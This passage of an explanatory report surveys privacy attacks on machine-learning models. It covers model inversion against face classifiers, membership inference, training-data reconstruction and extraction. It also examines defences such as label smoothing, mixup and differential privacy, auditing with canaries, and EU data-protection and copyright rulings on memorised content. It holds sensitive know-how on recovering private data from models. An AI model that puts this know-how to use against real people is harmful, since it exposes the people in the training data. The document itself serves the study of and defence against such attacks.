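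To examine why negative smoothing worked, Struppek and colleagues also ran the attack on three FaceScrub networks from the same starting faces, using each network to guide the search. Attack accuracy was 83% with the ordinary network and 17% with the negatively smoothed one, whose gradients kept changing direction from step to step. This suggests that negative smoothing misdirected the search, without necessarily removing private information from the network. The label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues, which uses no confidences or gradients, worked about as well with negative smoothing as without it.

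The protection also varied between networks. On CelebA, negative smoothing reduced attack accuracy from 76% to 73% for a DenseNet-121, but by 55 percentage points for the ResNet-152.

### Protection through false certainty

*Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) reports that negative smoothing stalls the search in the same way as the defences BiDO and MIDRE, by making the network overconfident about strangers, an effect the paper calls false certainty. The average top confidence for a stranger was 0.90 with negative smoothing, higher than with either BiDO or MIDRE. This would be a serious security failure at a login kiosk, because the negatively smoothed network accepted nearly 98% of strangers when the threshold was set to admit 95% of known people.

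The researchers trained eight versions of each of these three defences at different strengths, and the versions that were more confident about strangers leaked less. They then used temperature scaling to test whether the confidence itself was responsible. Lowering the confidence of defended networks made the attack more accurate. Raising an undefended network's average confidence about strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 cut attack accuracy from 90% to 56%, although the network still gave the same top answer for every photograph.

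So overconfidence obstructs the attack, at least with the attack's published settings. It is only part of the explanation, because even after the defended networks became less confident about strangers than the undefended one, they still leaked slightly less.

Mixup seemed to avoid the problem. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, it cut Plug & Play's attack accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93%, while the model's accuracy on new photographs fell only from 96.4% to 94.6%. The model's average confidence about strangers also fell, from 0.42 to 0.27. Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy of all the defences in seven of the eight combinations of two datasets, two kinds of network and two attacks.

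Since mixup also softens the labels, the researchers compared it with ordinary positive smoothing, which softens them without blending the pictures. Smoothing gave no protection, with an attack accuracy of 86.27%, so mixup's protection appears to come from blending the pictures. Inside the network, mixup spread out the representations of each person's photographs and moved different people closer together, while smoothing did the opposite.

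### The same edits against a better search

All of those attacks used their published settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, from October 2026, tested negative smoothing and mixup against versions of Plug & Play adapted to use larger search steps and a different loss. The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 networks.

| Training | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, best of three attacks | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, best of three attacks |
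|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Mixup, strength 0.4 | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |

On FaceScrub, negative smoothing lost most of its apparent protection. Even under the standard attack, gradients from the network trained with it visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, so they contained information that the search had not used well. Struppek and colleagues had tried a larger step and a different loss against negative smoothing separately but not together, so they underestimated how much the network could reveal.

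Mixup lost nearly all its protection on both datasets. On FaceScrub, the faces rebuilt from the mixup network were about as close to the real ones as those rebuilt from the undefended network, with FaceNet distances of 0.725 and 0.712 respectively. On CelebA, the faces from the mixup network were slightly closer than those from the undefended one.

These results don't directly contradict the 10.93% in *Confidently Wrong*, because that experiment used mixup at a strength of 2.5, which blends the photographs much more evenly. Even the standard attack reached 48.8% against the weaker setting. Smith and colleagues also attacked only 100 people per network and trained their own networks, so small differences between the papers mean little. Neither paper tested the adapted attacks on mixup at the higher strength, so the 10.93% shows only that one attack failed with its usual settings.

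Negative smoothing on CelebA is the exception. The adapted attacks hardly improved on the standard one, and attack accuracy stayed at about half that of the undefended network. This could be real protection, but the FaceScrub results give reason to suspect that the attack needs different settings for that network.

### Why calibration and privacy are separate

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, while leakage depends on what the model's behaviour reveals about particular people or records. Suppose the kiosk is 99% confident about its training photographs and right 99% of the time, and 80% confident about new ones and right 80% of the time. It is well calibrated on both sets, but the difference in confidence would help an attacker trace the training photographs. Suppose instead that a broken kiosk ignores the camera and always gives each of its 500 patients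 a confidence of 0.2%. If all the patients use it equally often, it is perfectly calibrated and reveals nothing about anyone's face. If it always names patient 212 with 90% confidence, it is badly calibrated but still reveals nothing about anyone's face.

In real models too, changing only the temperature has little effect on tracing attacks. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), temperatures of 1.1 to 1.2 reduced an attack's AUC by less than 2%. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the same range lowered another attack's AUC from 0.850 to 0.831. Both attacks compare the target model with a reference model over short stretches of text, and the temperature affects both models in much the same way. A temperature of 1.5 reduced the first attack's AUC by 8.8%, but it also made the generated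 text repetitive and incoherent.

*Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that raises the temperature of the target model's own outputs to imitate a model that has learned its training text less well, and uses the result as the reference. "Calibration" in that title means adjusting the attacker's score, as in difficulty calibration.

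Label smoothing could hide memorised text from some users without removing it. Suppose a language model has learned a 50-token passage perfectly, but smoothing with a strength of 0.1 has held the probability of each correct token to about 0.9. A user who samples from the model's probabilities would get the whole passage about once in 200 attempts, while one who always takes the most likely token would get it the first time.

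A developer who smooths labels or blends photographs to improve calibration can't tell from the calibration error whether the model has become more or less private. The model trained on the edited data needs its own leakage tests, with attacks adapted to the edit.

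## What does differential privacy guarantee against each attack?

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented, whereas a leakage test covers only the attacks that were tried. The limit applies to the effect of a single record, so it works well against tracing but still allows much of model inversion.

### The definition

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training program that uses some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

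P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for an ε of 0.1 and 2.7 for an ε of 1. Some researchers take "differ in one record" to mean adding or removing a record, while others take it to mean replacing one, so values of ε from different papers aren't always comparable.

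The allowance, δ, has to be tiny. A program that published one of the clinic's 10,000 photographs at random would satisfy the replacement version of the definition with an ε of 0 and a δ of 1/10,000. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle say in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) that meaningful protection against tracing needs an ε of about 1 and a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records. The photograph example suggests that δ should be well below that limit.

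Differential privacy requires randomness in training. Balle and colleagues point out that if training always produced the same weights from the same data, an attacker who knew all the other records could train the model with and without the target's record and see which version matched the released model.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method of private training is called DP-SGD:

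1. Form a batch by including each training example with probability q.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate.
4. Update the weights with the result, and repeat for T steps.
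5. Calculate the total ε from q, σ, T and δ.

Clipping stops any one photograph from moving the sum by more than C, and the noise hides movements of that size. Hayes and colleagues give a rough formula for the total:

ε ≈ q √(T ln(1/δ)) / σ

For example, 10,000 steps with a q of 0.01, a σ of 1 and a δ of 1/100,000 give an ε of about 3.4. Taking four times as many steps would double ε. Developers often use more exact calculations.

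The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, and no later processing of the model can weaken it. In federated learning, it protects a client from the server only if the noise is added before the server sees the update.

### The limit on tracing

Let S be the set of models for which an attacker would say that the target's record was in the training data. The probability of S is the true-positive rate if the record was there and the false-positive rate if it wasn't, so the definition becomes

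TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026), a paper on measuring privacy, combines this with the matching inequality for "no" answers, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε (1 − TPR) + δ. If δ is 0, together they give these limits:

| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at 1% false positives | Highest TPR at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
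| 4 | 55 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The definition covers every pair of datasets, including those an attacker has poisoned. With an ε of 1, no amount of poisoning could raise the true-positive rate above 0.27% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whereas poisoning with mislabelled copies raised it to 59% on CIFAR-10. With an ε of 8, the guarantee would allow almost perfect tracing.

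### The limit on reconstruction

The same ε goes further against reconstruction, where the attacker usually has far more than two possibilities to choose between. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a training photograph of a car with a four-digit number plate. Suppose the attacker knows everything else in the training data but has no idea which of the 10,000 numbers is right. If κ is the attacker's chance of success before seeing the model, here 1/10,000, and δ is 0, then Balle and colleagues proved that

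chance of success after seeing the model ≤ κ × e^ε

If the model were trained without the photograph, any number the attacker guessed from it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Adding the photograph to the training data can multiply the probability of any guess by at most e^ε, so the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε in 10,000.

| Equally likely candidates | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
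|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

If an attacker considered all 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images equally likely, ε would have to reach about 22,700 before this formula allowed reconstruction with certainty. Balle and colleagues conclude that even a large ε can prevent reconstruction if the record contains many values and the attacker knows little about them. But reconstruction is easier for real attackers, who know what faces look like and may want only part of an image, such as a number plate. κ also depends on what the attacker can learn from the other records, such as other photographs of the same patient. To turn ε into a limit on reconstruction, a developer therefore has to estimate what the attacker already knows.

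*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) instead sets a minimum average error for reconstructions. This bound is clearest for an attacker with no prior knowledge, but the paper acknowledges that real attackers have some, such as knowing that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

Hayes and colleagues calculated a tighter limit on attack success for DP-SGD directly from the noise. They gave the attacker every noisy gradient and a shortlist of ten candidates, and their best attack came close to the limit. They found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk. With an ε of 4 and 100 training steps, the limit was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and 35% when it used 99%. Their attacks succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

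Without a shortlist, the attacker did much worse. An attack that used all the noisy gradients began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Why a class can survive

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the population. Most of the warfarin attack's success didn't depend on the patient's own record, so most of that success would remain if the dosing formula were differentially private but still predicted doses well.

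A person's typical face is also harder to protect, because the guarantee usually covers one photograph and a person may supply many. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced face generators into inversion attacks, used 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people, or 30 each on average. Removing all 30 of a person's photographs can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(30ε), so the guarantee for the person is only 30ε. With an ε of 1 per photograph, that factor is e³⁰, or about ten trillion. A δ above zero also grows, by more than 30 times. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) says that differential privacy hides whether a record took part but not the overall distribution.

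Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 and concluded that standard private training did little against their inversion attack. They used handwritten digits instead of faces because they couldn't train a useful private face classifier. Even with an ε of 0.1, the attack did better than filling in the missing parts of an image from public data alone, and lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 made it more accurate. They suggest that limiting what a model learns from each example may push it towards the general features of the class, which inversion recovers. But each digit had nearly 7,000 training images, so recovering a typical "7" doesn't expose any individual.

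*Robust Privacy* (2026) did test faces, using the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues on a classifier of 1,000 celebrities.

| Training | Accuracy of the classifier | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 73% |
| DP-SGD, little noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |

Training with noise clearly hindered the attack, but the formal guarantee can't explain why, since ε was between 3 million and 115 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The paper promotes a rival defence, and its private training used batches of only 64 photographs, which makes the noise unusually harmful to accuracy. Larger batches might have given the same accuracy with a much smaller ε.

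### Protection per person

A developer can instead define neighbouring datasets as those that differ in all of one person's records. Qiuchen Zhang did this in a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Differentially Private Deep Learning*, for a face classifier in which each class was one of 153 people. In each step, the training program averages the gradients of a person's photographs, clips that average and adds noise, so a person with 200 photographs has no more influence than a person with two.

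The thesis compared the two kinds of protection at equal accuracy, between 99% and 99.5%. The attack still produced recognisable faces with protection per photograph, at an ε of 2.7 to 9.1, but not with protection per person, where the results were less similar to the real photographs. This supports protecting the whole person, but it isn't a formal guarantee. The per-person ε was 40 to 62, and δ was 0.01, more than one divided by the number of people. The attack also searched pixels directly, without a face generator, so a modern attack might have recovered more.

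A strong per-person guarantee would make a login classifier useless. Suppose someone replaced all of patient 212's photographs with a stranger's before training. The kiosk would then match the real patient to number 212 only by chance, about once in 500 times. If δ is 0, training on the real photographs can raise that chance by a factor of at most e^ε. With a per-person ε of 1, the kiosk could recognise a patient only about 0.5% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it would need an ε of at least 6.2.

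The classifier for a genetic disorder has no such conflict if it learns from many patients. Removing one patient's data barely changes what it learns about the disorder, so it can work well and still protect each patient.

### What private training costs

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At the time, the model was the largest of its kind with public weights. On two standard tests, it scored well below Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and slightly above GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

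| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1% | 6.0% |

Privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

Training takes so much computing because the batches must be large. Each step adds noise to a billion coordinates, and the length of the noise vector is about 19,000 times the clipping limit C. The clipped gradients from a batch of 1,000 sequences sum to at most 1,000 times C, so the noise would be much larger than the gradient. Google used about 518,000 sequences per step on 2,048 chips. Over 100,000 steps, that is about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the training set.

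In return, the model showed no detectable memorisation. When Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the rest of a passage exactly or nearly exactly. All the earlier Gemma models that Google trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages.

The formal guarantee is narrower than this result. It gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and it treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Seven identical sequences would have a combined ε of 14, which corresponds to a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 100 sequences even if it appears only once.

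How much accuracy an image classifier loses to differential privacy depends heavily on ε and on the use of public data. Hayes and colleagues started from a network trained on public photographs and privately trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 61.9% with an ε of 1, 89.1% with an ε of 10 and 93.9% without privacy. Domingo-Ferrer argues that differential privacy can lower accuracy by ten points or more at meaningful settings, and that this loss may be unnecessary if the attacks are less dangerous than researchers assume. The CIFAR-10 results support his claim about accuracy at an ε of 1, but at an ε of 10 the loss was under five points.

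### Is a large ε worth anything?

Developers who need accuracy often choose an ε of around 8. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call the worst-case value of such a guarantee dubious, since e⁸ is about 3,000. Yet attacks on models with a large ε often fail. For example, Balle and colleagues trained a network to recover a missing record, and it failed against privately trained classifiers even at values of ε too large to rule out tracing. One possible explanation is that the mathematical analysis overestimates the leakage.

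Privacy auditing tests this by attacking the training program itself. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The auditor chooses a dataset and a canary, a planted record that should be easy to detect. For each run, a coin toss decides whether the canary goes in. The auditor trains the model, scores how strongly it seems to contain the canary, and finally counts the errors. Turning the tracing limit around gives

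ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and flags 500 of the first group and 10 of the second. With a negligible δ, the estimate of ε is ln 50, or 3.9. Using 95% confidence intervals for both rates to allow for chance lowers it to about 3.2. If the developer claimed an ε of 1, the proof or the software must be wrong. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) uses the same comparison to detect violated guarantees.

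Even if the attack were right in all of those 2,000 runs, this would show only that ε is at least 5.6, because 1,000 runs without a false positive can't rule out a false-positive rate of a few in a thousand. Confirming an ε of 8 this way would take more than 20,000 runs. Auditors therefore also plant many canaries in a single run. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) get tighter results from one run by using the canaries' full scores instead of turning each score into a yes or no.

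Audits of DP-SGD provide little evidence that its formal guarantee is too pessimistic. Modi and colleagues report that audits have come within about 30% of the formal ε in a broad range of settings, including some in which the auditor saw only the final model. Real attacks can still fail where audits succeed, because auditors choose canaries that leak as much as possible, such as mislabelled pictures, and usually know far more than a real attacker. An ordinary photograph may be much safer than ε implies, but the developer can't promise that for every patient.

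Modi and colleagues also added a filter to DP-SGD that drops suspicious examples during training. The formal ε stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed, but the ε measured in an audit fell to nearly 0. Canaries designed to get past the filter also leaked less than they had without it. The researchers say that either the filtered method is more private or current audits miss some leakage. The second explanation is plausible, because the filter removes the kind of outlier that auditors plant. A patient with an unusual photograph that the filter didn't catch would still have only the formal guarantee.

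## How serious are these attacks outside the laboratory, and what does the law say?

Private training makes models less accurate, so it matters whether the attacks it prevents are a real danger. Domingo-Ferrer thinks most are not. In his view, European regulation treats releasing a model as about as risky as releasing its training data, even though someone who has only the model still needs an attack that works.

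### The sceptical case

Domingo-Ferrer's objection to tracing, that people can plausibly deny being in the data, doesn't apply if the data cover the whole population. But in that case, he adds, the attacker already knows that the target is included. The attacker might still learn the target's income from the matching records, but only if those records all show similar incomes. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review he wrote with Jebreel and Sánchez. None of the attacks they reviewed gave reliable answers with a reasonable amount of computation against models that were accurate and not overfitted.

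An attacker could use tracing to rebuild a record by testing every possible version of it. A record with ten fields and ten possible values for each has 10 billion versions, and the best tracing attacks also require shadow models. For records with at least 64 bits of information, Domingo-Ferrer considers the search as hopeless as guessing a cryptographic key. An attacker who tries only the most likely versions will mostly find common records, which are less sensitive than unusual ones.

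Attacks on gradients avoid this search but are mostly limited to federated learning. Domingo-Ferrer also doubts that attackers could tell when they had reconstructed a real training example. He makes the same objection to the attack on deleted records, whose designers measured success by comparing their results with the true records. He regards prompting a chatbot for someone's details as another form of guessing, though he accepts that fine-tuned language models are far more vulnerable to tracing than pretrained ones.

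### Replies to the sceptical case

An attack can harm someone even when it gives the attacker much less than the certainty Domingo-Ferrer asks about. An employer who thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant is in an HIV clinic's data may reject the applicant, who will never get the chance to deny it. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that membership reveals the disease in this case.

The search argument applies only to attackers who rebuild records by tracing. Attacks on weights recover records by solving equations, and a generative model produces the candidates itself. The attacker can often check these candidates, since a long word-for-word passage is unlikely to be a coincidence, and they can call a phone number to test it. An attacker who reconstructs deleted records doesn't need to check every result if they have tested the method on similar data and know how often it works.

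Some people, such as patients with atypical photographs, are also at greater risk than average, and may be exposed even when the average patient is safe.

Attacks also improve, as the adapted attacks on Trap-MID showed. A company can add a filter to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded weights, so anyone who kept a copy can try newer attacks on them.

### Who could attack, and who would be hurt?

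| Attack | Likely attacker | Access and cost | People most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | An employer, insurer or acquaintance who has the record | Confidence scores, and often many shadow models | Patients in a dataset about one disease; people with unusual records |
| Attribute inference | Someone who knows most of a person's record | A few queries, or the weights for stronger attacks | Groups whose hidden attribute is easy to predict, including people outside the data |
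| Model inversion | Someone who has downloaded or stolen a face classifier | Minutes on one graphics processor with the weights; thousands of queries without them | People enrolled in face recognition |
| Reconstruction from weights | A skilled attacker who has the starting weights | Hours on one graphics processor for a few dozen small pictures | People in small fine-tuning datasets |
| Reconstruction from updates | Whoever runs the server in federated learning | Exact updates, preferably from a single training step | Patients of the participating clinics, especially those with atypical pictures |
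| Extraction | An ordinary user of a generative model | From a few dollars for a book that the model has memorised | People whose details appear repeatedly in the data; authors |

The attacks that take the least computing are not always the most harmful. Extracting a famous novel takes little computing but reveals no private information, while tracing a patient may take a lot and reveal a diagnosis.

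Evidence of actual harm is scarce. Researchers have extracted real people's contact details from GPT-2 and photographs of individuals from image generators, but these were tests, and they didn't identify anyone who had been harmed as a result. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority wrote that such attacks on language models were being carried out only for scientific research (HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024)). That is one authority's view at the time, and it doesn't cover face classifiers. Victims would also seldom find out, because an attacker who has the weights leaves no queries for the company to notice, and a rejected job applicant doesn't learn what the employer knew. The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

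### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a trained model meets this definition, anyone who stores or shares it needs a legal basis, and the people in the training data may have rights over the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national data protection authorities, addressed this in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats some models as personal data because of what they are designed to do, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. The clinic's login classifier is probably one of these, since its purpose is to identify the patients it was trained on.

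For other models, authorities have to decide case by case. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant "for any data subject":

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not

The assessment must cover all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and future technical developments. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand stronger attacks than one that only a company's employees can use.

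The words "any data subject" set a worst-case standard, so a low average attack success rate is not enough. The EDPB sets no numerical limit, so a developer can't tell which ε would be small enough. The EDPB names differential privacy as one technique that authorities should look for, along with measures against overfitting. It also warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the developer's documents don't show that its measures work, an authority may find that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

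The EDPB's test differs from the baseline test, which compares models trained with and without a person's data. Both tests cover people whose data were used in training, but the EDPB doesn't subtract what an attacker could have inferred anyway. It counts information that is "inaccurate (because statistically inferred)" as extractable personal data. On a broad reading, this could include the guesses about patients' genes made from the warfarin formula, most of which had little to do with the patients' own records.

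The opinion lists tracing, attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data as attacks to test, and cites the 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, such as compromising privacy. For models that make predictions, it divides privacy attacks into data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction. It discusses model inversion under data reconstruction and covers extraction from generative models separately. The taxonomy gives developers a common vocabulary but doesn't define how much leakage is acceptable.

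### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded that large language models store no personal data. It argued that a model breaks text into tokens and learns only how they relate. For example, the name "Mia Müller" becomes the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about language rather than about Mia Müller. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

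Hamburg also questioned whether successful extraction would change this. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and ruling that out usually requires the training data. The EU's Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Hamburg thought privacy attacks might be unlawful and take too much effort.

If Hamburg's view is right, people can't demand that a developer delete their personal data from a language model, although they can still make demands about its inputs and outputs. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully. Under the EDPB's approach, the company should first make an appropriate check of how the model was developed, unless the model is anonymous.

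The argument from tokens is weak. A text file also consists of small units that mean little alone, but it matters whether someone can recover the text. Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from its first few words, so relationships between tokens can preserve a long text. Hamburg's point about effort is stronger, because a famous novel is much easier to extract than a private person's details that appeared once in the training data. But that supports examining each model, as the EDPB requires, rather than declaring all of them anonymous.

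### Attempts to change the definition

The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026, apply a Court of Justice ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Under the guidelines, data are safely anonymous if a holder can't isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. If the data fail one of these criteria, further analysis is needed to decide whether they are anonymous.

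For models, this could mean that a classifier is anonymous for a partner who can only query it but personal data for the hospital that has the weights and the patient list. It would be harder to argue that a published model is anonymous. The guidelines cite a case about a press release in which the Court took account of investigative journalists' skills, and by analogy the developer of a published model would have to consider skilled researchers. In genetics, resources other than the holder's own may also count. Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'* that excluding relatives from receiving a dataset doesn't rule out the use of their DNA to identify someone in it. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

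The European Commission wanted to go further and change the GDPR itself. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that its proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would have removed pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, from the regulation's scope to make AI training easier. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that a definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

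The member states announced their own position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It adds standards for pseudonymisation and keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A Council working paper describes a new Article 29a that would move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text. Rudl reports that the member states would also let companies train on personal data without pseudonymising it if they have a legitimate interest, subject to people's right to object. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. The existing definition therefore still applies in December 2026.

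### Is a memorised work a copy?

Copyright courts have also had to consider what a model contains. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorising the lyrics in the model and giving them to users were both acts of reproduction, even though GPT-4 and GPT-4o held the lyrics as probability values instead of plain text (Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). German law allows copying for text and data mining, and the court accepted that this covers preparing training data, but not training the model itself.

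OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what they prompted the model to produce. According to the law firm CMS, the court held OpenAI responsible as the model's developer and provider, and rejected the idea that rightholders had implicitly agreed to such use. It prohibited further infringement and ordered OpenAI to disclose information, but left damages for later, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains. The ruling concerns copyright and doesn't bind data protection authorities, but the court rejected the premise that a model can't contain a text because it stores only numbers.

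One week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge rejected this claim because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training, so the court did not decide whether training on the photographs was lawful.

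The two rulings apply different laws to different evidence. In Munich, GEMA could point to particular lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. Getty's claim concerned the model as a whole, and extraction research suggests that an image generator can reproduce very few of its training pictures. But Stable Diffusion did produce near-identical copies of some of its training pictures, so a finding that weights contain no copies can't be right for every picture and model. Courts would do better to consider each work separately, since the same language model can reproduce almost all of one book and almost none of another.

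Either ruling could change on appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the Munich Higher Regional Court could refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, as the Swiss law firm MME (2026) notes. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the appeal as pending. In London, the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy if it stores none of the works.
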